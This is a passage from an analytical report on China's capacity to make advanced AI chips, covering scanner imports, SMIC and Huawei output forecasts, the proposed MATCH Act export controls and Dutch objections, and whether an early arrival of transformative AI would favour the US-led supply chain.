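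The share of scanner time China gives to AI matters far more than anything else. If scanners ran at their advertised speed, SMIC's entire advanced capacity of 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month would occupy only about 5 to 13 of them. Even if the real number is three times as high, most of the 298 scanners must be making other products, such as ordinary memory or 28 nm chips, or sitting idle until the rest of their production lines are ready. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of the lower ceiling, and some of it relies on foreign dies and memory.

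Brown and Khan describe several ways to raise AI's share. A company can upgrade an older production line, move scanners or their key parts to an advanced fab, or send half-finished wafers from one fab to another so that each does some of the steps. But China first has to remove the bottlenecks in other tools, memory and packaging, and it would then have to accept fewer phones and less ordinary memory, or import more of both.

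If one year's purchases of scanners could sustain millions of wafers, a lack of scanners can't be what limits Huawei in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's target for that year at 1.6 million processor dies, which would take only about 28,000 wafers at a 40% yield. This weakens the institute's argument that producing these dies is China's most consequential bottleneck and that lithography is the best choke point within it. Its warning about later years is more convincing. It estimates that China has only 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chain but that the gap in processor dies could close much faster than many policymakers expect. China already has enough scanners to grow quickly for several years once it has enough of everything else.

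### With and without more imported scanners

Brown and Khan studied how far that growth could go. As Brown explained on ChinaTalk, they assumed that China solves everything except lithography, the hardest step, and calculated how many AI chips the country's scanners could print.

In the first scenario, China gets no more foreign scanners, moves all the ones it has to its most advanced fabs, and uses them only for AI chips. Brown says China's output would still be "something like a tenth" of US production through 2035. US production presumably includes the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan for American designers. Chinese-made scanners don't change the result much, because Brown doesn't expect good enough machines at a useful scale until sometime in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project's mid-2030s estimate is similar.

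These assumptions are very favourable to China, which seems to make the result a strong argument for cutting off imports, but the result also depends on how fast US production grows. Brown and Khan's figure of at least 80,000 H100-equivalents per scanner gives a total of about 24 million a year, which is about what Nvidia already makes. For 24 million to be only a tenth of US production, US production would have to grow about tenfold, or just under 30% a year if it took until 2035.

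Such growth is plausible. Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI computing will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with annual growth slowing from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25. The world would then add about 36 gigawatts in the first year and 75 in the last. If annual additions stayed at 75 gigawatts until 2035, each new gigawatt would have to deliver about five times as much computing for output to reach ten times its 2026 level. Nine years of chip improvements could probably achieve that. But if American growth stalled, China's ceiling would be much more than a tenth, even with no new scanners.

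In the second scenario, China continues to import about 90 scanners a year. Brown says China could then be near or even at parity with the US in ten years, but only if US production tapered off while China's accelerated, and China made a concerted effort to prioritize AI.

More scanners alone would not close the gap with US production. Nine more years at that rate would add about 810 machines, bringing the fleet from 298 to about 1,100. If 298 scanners correspond to a tenth of US production, 1,100 correspond to a little over a third. China can't close the rest of the gap by giving AI a larger share of capacity, because the first scenario already assumes that all of it goes to AI. It would need better yields and designs than the study assumes for the existing fleet, or a slowdown in the United States.

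Growth in the US-led chain could slow, because it is also limited by lithography. Europe 2031 forecasts that a shortage of EUV machines will be the main cause of slower growth. Based on an estimate by Dylan Patel, it projects around 700 EUV machines worldwide by 2031. In theory, these could make enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI computing between 2026 and 2031, about twice what Europe 2031 forecasts, but the machines are also used to make chips for phones and other products. If ASML can't build EUV machines much faster, US production could level off just as China's additional immersion scanners come into use.

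Zakaria asked Brown whether parity was a 1% scenario or likely enough to worry policymakers. Brown objected to framing the question as whether China beats the United States. He argued that the relative advantage matters, and that nothing special happens when China makes one more chip than the United States. This is a reasonable point, and it means that parity is the wrong figure to take from the study. Continued imports would matter a great deal even if they only raised China's output from a tenth of US production to a third.

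The MATCH Act, which @lithos_graphein reports is now part of the Senate's defence bill, would ban all sales of immersion scanners to China. A ban would reduce the number of scanners China has in 2035 much more than the number of AI chips it makes in 2027, because China already has many scanners that it isn't yet using for AI.

### What a balanced Chinese market would mean

Goldman Sachs has a more detailed forecast for Chinese wafers, but it compares them with Chinese demand instead of US production. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* summarises the bank's figures for all chips at 7 nm and below. Supply grows by 46% a year and demand by 17%. The 2025 wafer numbers below follow from those growth rates:

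| | 2025 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand (wafers a month) | 129,000 | 619,000 |
| Chinese supply (wafers a month) | 9,000 | 410,000 |
| Share of demand that Chinese fabs can't meet | 92% | 34% |

Goldman assumes that SMIC adds 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year from 2026 to 2031 and 20,000 a year after that. It expects SMIC's yield on advanced chips to rise from 23% in 2026 to 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035, compared with more than 90% at TSMC for some designs.

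Goldman's starting point of 9,000 wafers a month is far below the lowest published estimate of SMIC's capacity, which is just under 20,000. Goldman may be counting only usable output. If SMIC started 45,000 wafers a month in 2025, as SemiAnalysis estimates, and about a fifth of the chips worked, usable output would be about 9,000. If so, 410,000 usable wafers in 2035 would require fabs to start about 550,000 a month at a 75% yield. SMIC plans to add 260,000–380,000, so other companies such as Hua Hong would have to supply much of the rest.

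China could just about reach Goldman's figure of 550,000 wafers a month without importing more scanners, but only by taking scanners away from memory and older chips. That output would occupy about 120 immersion scanners at their advertised speed, or about 250 at half that speed, and 250 is most of the better machines China owns.

Memory would then be a serious problem. If half of the 410,000 usable wafers were used for processors like the Ascend 950DT, they would yield enough dies for about 90 million H100-equivalents a year. Those processors would need roughly 700 million HBM stacks. CXMT's current and planned fabs might reach a little over 600,000 wafers a month. Even if all of that capacity went to HBM at a 70% yield, it would supply less than half of the stacks needed. Goldman's figure is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips China could finish while each one needs so much memory.

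Bernstein forecasts that supply in the Chinese market will match demand by 2028, while Goldman still expects a large shortage in 2035. The two may be counting different chips, since Goldman includes everything at 7 nm or below, even phone processors. They may also disagree about how much Chinese companies will want to buy, which is at least as hard to predict as how much SMIC can make.

Neither forecast implies that China will catch up with the United States. A market is in balance when domestic fabs make as many chips as domestic customers want to buy at the going price. If Chinese companies order five million H100-equivalents in a year and Chinese fabs deliver five million, the Chinese market is in balance, even if American companies buy fifty million that year.

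Low Chinese demand can bring the market closer to balance without any increase in chip production. Customers may have less money to spend on AI than their American competitors, or they may rent computing in Malaysia instead of buying Ascend chips. Some will also stop buying when prices rise, and prices for several Chinese AI chips rose by 20–50% in 2026.

At Goldman's growth rate of 17% a year, Chinese demand for advanced wafers would grow almost fivefold in ten years. If American purchases of AI computing grew by 30% a year, they would increase almost fourteenfold. China could then meet all of its own demand and still be further behind the United States than when it started, unless its chips improved much faster than American ones.

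Wafer counts also leave out how many working transistors each wafer holds. TSMC's 3 nm process fits twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's N+3. If yields were 90% for TSMC and 75% for SMIC, a TSMC wafer would have about 2.4 times as many working transistors. By 2035, TSMC will have moved on to denser processes. Even if China made as many advanced wafers as the US-led supply chain, it would have much less computing power.

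Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 China will have around 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, and the United States slightly less than 70%. If the current efficiency gap persists, China's share would be about 6.5% in H100-equivalents, or roughly a tenth of the American stock. China's share includes imported chips, so the share it could make itself would be smaller.

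## Can export controls delay independence, or do they hasten it?

The US Congress now largely controls whether China can keep importing around 90 immersion scanners a year, and in early December 2026 it was close to banning their sale to China. A ban would probably make China independent sooner, because its fabs would have to buy Chinese scanners and help improve them. But it would also leave China with far fewer scanners, and so fewer AI chips, until at least the mid-2030s. Both claims can be true, though people who argue about whether controls "backfire" often treat them as competing.

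### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would ban the sale of immersion DUV scanners to almost anyone in China, whereas current rules cover only some buyers. For certain Chinese chipmakers, it would also restrict sales of most other equipment and the servicing of machines they already own. The original bill named SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

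The servicing rules are meant to close a gap between American and allied restrictions. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers such as KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service machines in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can.

Washington can't cancel a Dutch export licence, so the MATCH Act relies on the American parts and technology inside foreign machines. In Trump's first term, the American content of an EUV scanner bound for China fell below the legal threshold, so US officials had to persuade the Dutch government to stop it, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill. U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which a House committee approved in April, would lower the threshold to zero for the equipment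 it covers.

The Senate has its own version, which Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes. The two texts differ on several points:

| | House committee text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Chinese companies covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, other advanced fabs and all Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, Huawei and the large memory makers |
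| Servicing of installed machines | Licence required, with a presumption of denial | Licence required, with a policy of denial |

This explains why most reports put the allies' deadline at 150 days while the Economist puts it at eight months, or about 240 days. The Senate's deadline would also reach 240 days with a full extension. If allies missed the deadline, the US government would have to impose the controls itself. China could keep buying before the deadline, and at 90 scanners a year it would receive about 37 more in 150 days or 59 in 240. It would probably try to speed up deliveries, as it did with HBM in December 2024.

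The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but it was likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Scott's was the last approval they needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not released the final text and still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

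Eastland's sources said the chip measures had changed little, except that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. The value of this concession depends on the final text, because a licence that officials almost always refuse works much like a ban.

### The Dutch response

The Dutch government wants to stop the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took his concerns to the US Commerce Secretary and members of Congress in June (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch were focusing on preventing its passage.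 Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

The Dutch mainly object to Washington deciding for them. They already require licences for some immersion scanners but insist that each country sets its own export policy. European politicians also see a double standard. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis, who complains that the United States wants to block European machines while letting some American firms sell AI chips to China.

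The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has supported the Dutch and insisted that European controls have "no leakage" (Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026)). The bill's supporters are worried about scanners that the rules allow ASML to sell, so their concern remains even if he is right that companies obey the rules.

European officials have had little success with the White House, which told them the bill was Congress's idea, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, refused to soften it to protect European industry. TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* reports that Sjoerdsma still hopes the Trump administration will choose not to carry it out. The administration would have some freedom in granting licences, but both versions of the bill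 require it to impose controls if allies do not.

### What happens to a scanner without servicing?

The House text defines servicing broadly to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether an engineer visits the fab or helps remotely.

Some parts of a scanner wear out within months, while others last many years. The laser is among the first to need maintenance. If it fires 6,000 pulses a second half of the time, and the chamber where gas produces the light lasts 50 billion pulses, the fab would need a new chamber about every six months. The seals and nozzles that control the water under the lens also wear, as does the surface that holds the wafer flat. Lenses degrade more slowly but are much harder to replace.

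A scanner can become useless for AI chips long before it stops working. Without recalibration, small errors in the lens and the wafer stage build up and make overlay worse. An extra overlay error of 2 or 3 nm could ruin many chips on SMIC's N+3 process, while the same machine might still print 28 nm chips for years. A fab could delay the problem by using its best-maintained scanners for the finest layers.

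Little public evidence supports the claim that Chinese scanners would fail within 12 to 18 months of losing support. Bernstein's analysts forecast that the original bill would make it almost impossible to maintain installed equipment and could freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level (Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*). But nobody outside the fabs knows how many spare parts they have stored.

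SMIC's experience without American toolmakers' support suggests a slower decline. The toolmakers had to stop supporting China's advanced fabs in October 2022, but SMIC has kept its advanced lines running for four years without official support and has introduced two improved versions of its 7 nm process. However, it may have obtained American parts through intermediaries, and an etcher is easier to maintain than a scanner.

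China could also strip many of its scanners for parts. Even if SMIC's advanced production needs 40 of the country's 298 better machines, more than 250 would remain. Taking parts from them would somewhat reduce China's output of memory and older chips, and many of their lasers would also be worn, but it could keep AI processor production going well beyond 18 months.

A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce output gradually. If the 298 scanners ran 60% of the time instead of 80%, China would lose as much capacity as it would by losing 75 scanners, which is about ten months of imports at the recent rate.

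### How a ban could help Chinese toolmakers

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the proposed restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made a similar argument about AI chips. Controls could help Chinese companies by giving them money that would otherwise go abroad, customers with no alternative, and foreign machines to take apart.

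China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025 and should account for about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. These sales help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead, so losing them could hurt the US-led supply chain even if no Chinese company benefited.

Chinese scanner makers could not take over much of the lost business at first, though. Chinese fabs spent about $6.5 billion a year on imported immersion scanners in 2024 and 2025. Aishengna plans to make about 20 in 2027, which would bring in less than $1.5 billion even at ASML's prices. Aishengna also has state backing, and it mostly lacks experience, which takes time to gain even with more money.

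A ban on scanner exports to China would help Chinese scanner makers by giving them captive customers. Fabs would have no better option for new capacity, so their engineers would have to help make Chinese scanners work, as they did with other Chinese tools after 2022.

The third concern is that Aishengna could take over machines that ASML can no longer service. The lithography veteran known as Lithos Graphein thinks this would probably happen, and that Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data, according to an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The staff would probably be more useful to Aishengna than the machines, because Chinese engineers have been taking ASML scanners apart for years. Fabs would be reluctant to hand over working scanners that they could not replace. If the final law lets ASML obtain servicing licences, the company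 could keep much of its Chinese workforce, which would reduce this risk.

Huang's argument is stronger for chips than for tools. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's processors, Huawei has fewer customers and SMIC has fewer orders to learn from. But Huawei can't meet demand in 2026, so it could lose some customers to Nvidia and still sell everything SMIC makes for it. Selling SMIC a scanner, by contrast, adds to its capacity for many years.

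ASML's Christophe Fouquet has said that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that controls are futile. His remark fits well with a weaker version of the backfire argument, in which a ban deprives China of years of production but also starts a domestic industry that would not otherwise exist. The EUV project in Shenzhen is an example.

### Beijing wanted independence, but the fabs did not

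Supporters of controls reply that China would pursue independence anyway. The record supports this, at least for the government. SMEE's founding, the Made in China 2025 plan and the purchase of the American toolmaker Mattson all came before the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019. Selling China more scanners would be very unlikely to make the government abandon such a long-standing policy.

Six years after Made in China 2025 began, Chinese suppliers still had only 8% of the country's chipmaking equipment market. Most fabs became willing to buy from them only after the export controls of October 2022.

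By a rough estimate from Bernstein's sales figures, if Chinese toolmakers' share had stayed at its 2021 level, market growth alone would have raised their domestic sales to about $4 billion in 2025, instead of $10 billion. Controls probably explain much of the difference, but subsidies and better tools would have brought Chinese suppliers some of the extra sales anyway. Separating these causes properly would require more years of sales data from before 2022.

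Imports grew by more than twice as much as domestic sales over the same four years, because the threat of further controls also led fabs to stockpile foreign tools. In lithography, China's share of ASML's equipment sales grew from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, though some of the increase came from older orders.

Progress in different types of tool loosely fits the argument that export controls backfire. Chinese companies have advanced quickly in etching, where the 2022 controls cut advanced fabs off from American tools, and slowly in immersion lithography, where imports continued. But etching tools are also much easier to develop, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the controls caused.

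The worst policy for the United States may be to threaten controls for years before imposing them. Chinese fabs already expect to lose access to ASML, and Beijing's 50% rule pushes them towards domestic tools even where foreign ones are legal. Leaving immersion scanners on sale would therefore not make the fabs as indifferent to domestic tools as they were in 2021, and it would let China import the machines it needs now while it prepares to do without them.

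### Earlier independence with fewer scanners

A ban could hasten independence and still reduce China's capacity, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that Chinese scanners would reach large-scale 7 nm production in 2035 without a ban, the AI Futures Project's central estimate, and that a ban brings this forward to 2033. Suppose also, generously, that Chinese companies then make 100 scanners a year, as Dylan Patel guessed, and that each is as good as ASML's.

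| From the start of 2028 to the end of 2035 | Scanners |
|---|---|
| Imports that China loses (90 a year for eight years) | 720 |
| Domestic scanners it gains (100 a year for two extra years) | 200 |
| Net loss | 520 |

If imports would have fallen to 45 a year anyway, a ban would still leave China with 160 fewer scanners. If imports would have continued at their recent rate, a ban would have to bring domestic mass production forward by more than seven years, to about 2028, for China to have as many scanners in 2035 as it would have had without one. No evidence on Chinese immersion scanners suggests that this is possible. After 2035, the ban would favour the United States less, because China would keep a larger scanner industry that no foreign government could shut down.

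One provision in the House text could also delay independence. It treats every Chinese toolmaker like an advanced fab, so it would restrict the foreign parts that go into Chinese tools. It also requires officials to consider controls on specific components, including lasers, optics and the chucks that hold wafers. Aishengna reportedly relies on Japanese components, and losing them could hurt it more than captive customers would help it. Chinese suppliers would then try to replace those parts too, but they would start from further behind.

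A sunset clause could also weaken the law's effect. The House text expires five years after enactment, which would be around the end of 2031. If the final version keeps the clause and Congress doesn't renew the law, ASML might return to the Chinese market before Chinese scanners are ready for large-scale 7 nm production. China would then have lost only a few years of imports. Fabs would have strong commercial reasons to buy from ASML again, though Beijing might still protect its own scanner makers.

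The ban would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new scanners. The Economist expects tighter supplies of these chips and of older memory. Foreign fabs could buy the scanners that ASML no longer sold to China and fill part of the gap, but they would probably charge more.

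### What China could do in return

Beijing has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism", according to TV3. Its most powerful response would be to restrict rare-earth exports. Chipmaking tools contain rare-earth magnets, so a supply interruption could hurt ASML and its American and Japanese counterparts directly. It would also hurt carmakers, defence companies and many others who have no part in the dispute.

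China has also put pressure on other countries by restricting exports of gallium and germanium. It announced licence requirements for both metals in July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its controls on DUV scanners, and banned their export to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington restricted HBM. Gallium is used in radar and power chips, and germanium in infrared optics and optical fibre. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium. Other countries can recover gallium from alumina refining and germanium from zinc refining, so this pressure should weaken over time, but new plants take years to build.

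Such threats have already limited American controls. In 2025 Washington ended its ban on design software as part of a deal over rare earths. Trump also agreed to suspend for one year a rule that extended controls to the affiliates of listed Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk, the United States has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024. Retaliation is probably not the only reason, because the administration has also been keen to sell AI chips to China.

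The MATCH Act would make it harder for a president to trade away export controls. Amuse on X considers this a mistake, because Trump would have less to offer allies or Beijing in negotiations. But it could also be an advantage, because Beijing has less reason to threaten a president who cannot give it what it wants. Beijing could still try to influence the licences for servicing, where officials may keep some discretion.

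Allies would carry much of the risk. IO+ reports that critics expect China to retaliate by restricting supplies of raw materials, and that Chinese decrees punish companies for complying with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by obeying American law. According to the parliamentary monitoring service 1848, Dutch members of parliament have asked their government what a possible Chinese "Malicious Entity List" would mean for Dutch companies.

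ChinaTalk suggests that a gradual, long-term restriction may be less likely to provoke another rare-earths crisis. That fits the ban on new scanners better than the limits on servicing. A sales ban would not close any existing fab, and most of its effect would come in the 2030s. A strict servicing ban would hurt SMIC and CXMT within months, which gives Beijing a stronger reason to retaliate. Yet by the rough estimates above, it would deprive China of the equivalent of only about 75 scanners, compared with 720 for the sales ban. If Washington has to give something up to avoid retaliation, lenient servicing licences would be a much smaller concession than continued scanner sales.

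## Why would early transformative AI favour the US-led supply chain?

If transformative AI arrived before about 2030, it would have to run on chips from fabs that already exist or are under construction. Most of the advanced fabs belong to the US-led supply chain, while China would still be testing its first immersion scanners. China could not change this in so short a time, however much it spent.

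### An early date is not the same as a fast takeoff

In a March 2026 interview with SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summed up the claim as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins." Dylan Patel replied that he didn't know what "fast timelines" meant. The phrase can mean either that transformative AI arrives soon or that AI improves quickly once it has arrived.

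The date of a takeoff determines how much chipmaking capacity each side has when it begins, and its speed determines how much either side can add before it ends. In the table below, a fast takeoff lasts less than two years. Two years is roughly how long an American AI data centre takes to go from project approval to running chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

| | Fast takeoff (under two years) | Slow takeoff (five years or more) |
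|---|---|---|
| Early (before 2030) | Nobody can build new fabs in time, so existing ones decide who gets chips. | The US-led chain starts ahead and can use AI revenue to expand, but the takeoff lasts into the years when Chinese scanners could reach mass production. |
| Late (mid-2030s or after) | Capacity at that date decides. China's share depends on how many scanners it has imported or built by then. | China has the most time, because its toolmakers can expand both before and during the takeoff. |

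Early transformative AI favours the US-led supply chain whether takeoff is fast or slow. A fast takeoff helps whoever is ahead when it begins, which may not be the United States if it begins late.

### The argument in four premises

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, from 2025, makes the case most directly. The group was defending a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research in 2027 and 2028, while China stays three to six months behind. Its reasoning, together with later versions by Dylan Patel and the American AI company Anthropic, comes down to four premises:

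1. The capability of AI depends on computing capacity.
2. Capacity takes years to add, because fabs and scanners do.
3. The US-led chain holds most of the capacity now.
4. An early lead brings in revenue and speeds up research, and both widen the lead.

The first three are enough to give the United States an advantage at an early date. The claim that the advantage would last also requires the fourth.

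### How much does computing capacity matter?

The computing used to train the most notable AI models has grown about fourfold every year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Leading Chinese researchers also think that a lack of computing holds them back. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports on a conference in Beijing in January 2026, where Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing as Chinese ones. Serving existing customers took up most of the Chinese labs' computing, which left little for research. Speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful, but he too said that China would have to make progress in advanced chipmaking.

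The AI Futures Project thinks better research would do little to make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model of a takeoff, AI increases the amount of research labour a thousandfold, with each AI worker as good as the best human researchers, but progress speeds up only about 25 times. The group concludes that having two to four times as much talent as the United States would barely help China.

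That conclusion is too strong. If a thousandfold increase in labour yields a 25-fold gain, progress grows with roughly the square root of labour (1,000^0.47 ≈ 25). By the same formula, two to four times as much talent would make Chinese research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. If computing has the remaining exponent of 0.53, a fivefold American advantage in computing would make American research 2.4 times as fast, which would still outweigh China's talent. But the group expects the leading American project to have at most twice the computing of a centralised Chinese one, which would make it only 1.4 times as fast. The argument therefore also depends on the group's other claim about talent, that China may have no advantage because the United States attracts researchers from around the world. The 25-fold figure also comes from a model that nobody has been able to test.

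The performance of Chinese models is a more serious problem for the first premise. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a 13-month lead (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). It attributes the missing half of that lead to distillation, in which Chinese labs train their models on American models' answers.

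The premise is probably true, but even a 13-month lead seems fairly short for 16 times the computing power. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds just over three months if they all add the same amount of time.

### How quickly can either side add capacity?

Data centres can be built faster than fabs. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Fabs need scanners, etchers and years of work on yields, and China also has to develop many of the machines. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforced them well and extended them to key equipment and components. In 2026 the group forecast that China would have its own DUV scanners in the mid-2030s,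 which falls between those two dates.

Existing chips quickly become less important, though. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, today's chips would make up only 9% of the total in two years. A country with many installed chips would soon fall behind if others made most of the new ones. So even if transformative AI arrives early, the American advantage depends more on continued access to TSMC's fabs and ASML's scanners than on the chips already installed.

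New chips also need electricity, and China has the advantage in supplying it. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. New transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that new American power sources waited five years on average for a grid connection in 2023, and that one of the largest makers of gas turbines has sold out through 2028. American companies bypass the grid by generating power on site, which can save a year or more but works less well for the largest data centres.

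The same paper notes that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. More electricity would therefore not give China more AI computing in the next few years. A power shortage could still hold back the United States and narrow the gap. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power through 2028, but thinks China's energy advantage would matter more in the 2030s.

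### Is China's share really 15%?

*Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and projected that these shares would stay about the same through 2027. This was a reasonable estimate at the time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found the same split among the systems in its dataset, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's share at 14% in 2025.

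Newer data suggests that 15% was too high. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China made itself. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which is possible because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China received about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

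The gap is also growing. The American share of new computing was 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's figures. The AI Futures Project could have predicted this from its own estimates that Chinese companies spent a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025 and that export controls made Chinese companies' computing about 60% more expensive. Together, these imply that American companies were buying 6.4 times as much computing as Chinese ones, which is more than the five-to-one lead they already had.

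The lower estimate of China's share matters most when comparing single projects. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would start to merge its computing in 2026 and put two thirds of it, or 10% of the world's total, into one national effort. The leading American company would have 15–20%. If China's overall share is only 10%, the same effort would have less than 7%, and the American company would have about 2–3 times as much computing, rather than 1.5–2 times.

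China has not visibly pooled its computing power either. According to 80,000 Hours, its industry is still divided between giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance and several start-ups. Some individual projects are large. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT processors at one site in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart (2026) in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. That would be half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but they would provide only as much computing power as about 80,000 H100s. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's own data centre in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

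The third premise is still weaker than these shares suggest, because Chinese companies can use chips that China neither makes nor hosts. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an IFP estimate that these companies have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including imported, smuggled and rented chips, and will have 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of the 2027 capacity would run on American-designed chips. IFP's sixteenfold American lead must use a narrower definition, since 16 times 4.6 million is more than the whole world seems to have. The US-led chain could therefore dominate chipmaking while its chips keep Chinese AI competitive. How much early transformative AI favours the United States depends partly on whether Washington restricts those sales and rentals.

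### Patel's version needs no AGI

Dylan Patel thinks the United States could pull ahead without a dramatic breakthrough. AI companies earn money from their existing models, investors use those earnings to justify new data centres, and the data centres let the companies train better models and serve more customers. China has not built data centres on that scale, so its companies could not serve as many customers even if their models were as good.

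Patel used the example of Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was about $20 billion in March 2026. He estimated that serving its customers took $13–14 billion a year in computing at rental prices, and that the data centres behind it had cost about $50 billion. He expected Anthropic's revenue to grow tenfold again at some point and doubted that China had the computing to match it.

Patel's case has become stronger since then. He sketched a linear projection in which Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue a month, and said some people would call this pessimistic. Annualised revenue would have reached $68 billion by the end of October on that projection, but Anthropic reported about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At Patel's ratio of $2.50 of investment per dollar of annual revenue, that revenue requires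 about $200 billion of data centres.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing in the quarter. Renting a gigawatt costs $10–13 billion a year, so this would pay for 3 to 4 gigawatts for the quarter. Patel's figure for March was 2 to 2.5 gigawatts, and he expected 5 or 6 by the end of the year.

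China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to 80,000 Hours. PYMNTS puts OpenAI's annualised revenue alone near $50 billion. A tenth of the two companies' combined revenue would be around $13 billion, enough to support perhaps $33 billion worth of data centres at Patel's ratio.

The gap in total investment is smaller but still very large. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs figures of $764 billion in capital spending in the United States and $102 billion in China. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* gives a wider gap for the years since 2022, $865 billion against $67 billion, but warns that much Chinese spending goes through state-backed telecoms companies and is hard to track.

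Hart reports that China's industry ministry plans to invest $532 billion over five years to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030. If the ministry counts operations at 16-bit precision, as is common, that is equivalent to about 10 million H100s, less than half the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 alone. State money can replace missing revenue for a while, but this plan would not close the gap.

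### What if the revenue stops growing?

Patel also said his argument could fail if the data centres earn mediocre returns. The United States would then have spent enormous sums on capacity it couldn't use profitably. Meanwhile, China would keep building its own complete supply chain and could eventually outproduce the US-led one.

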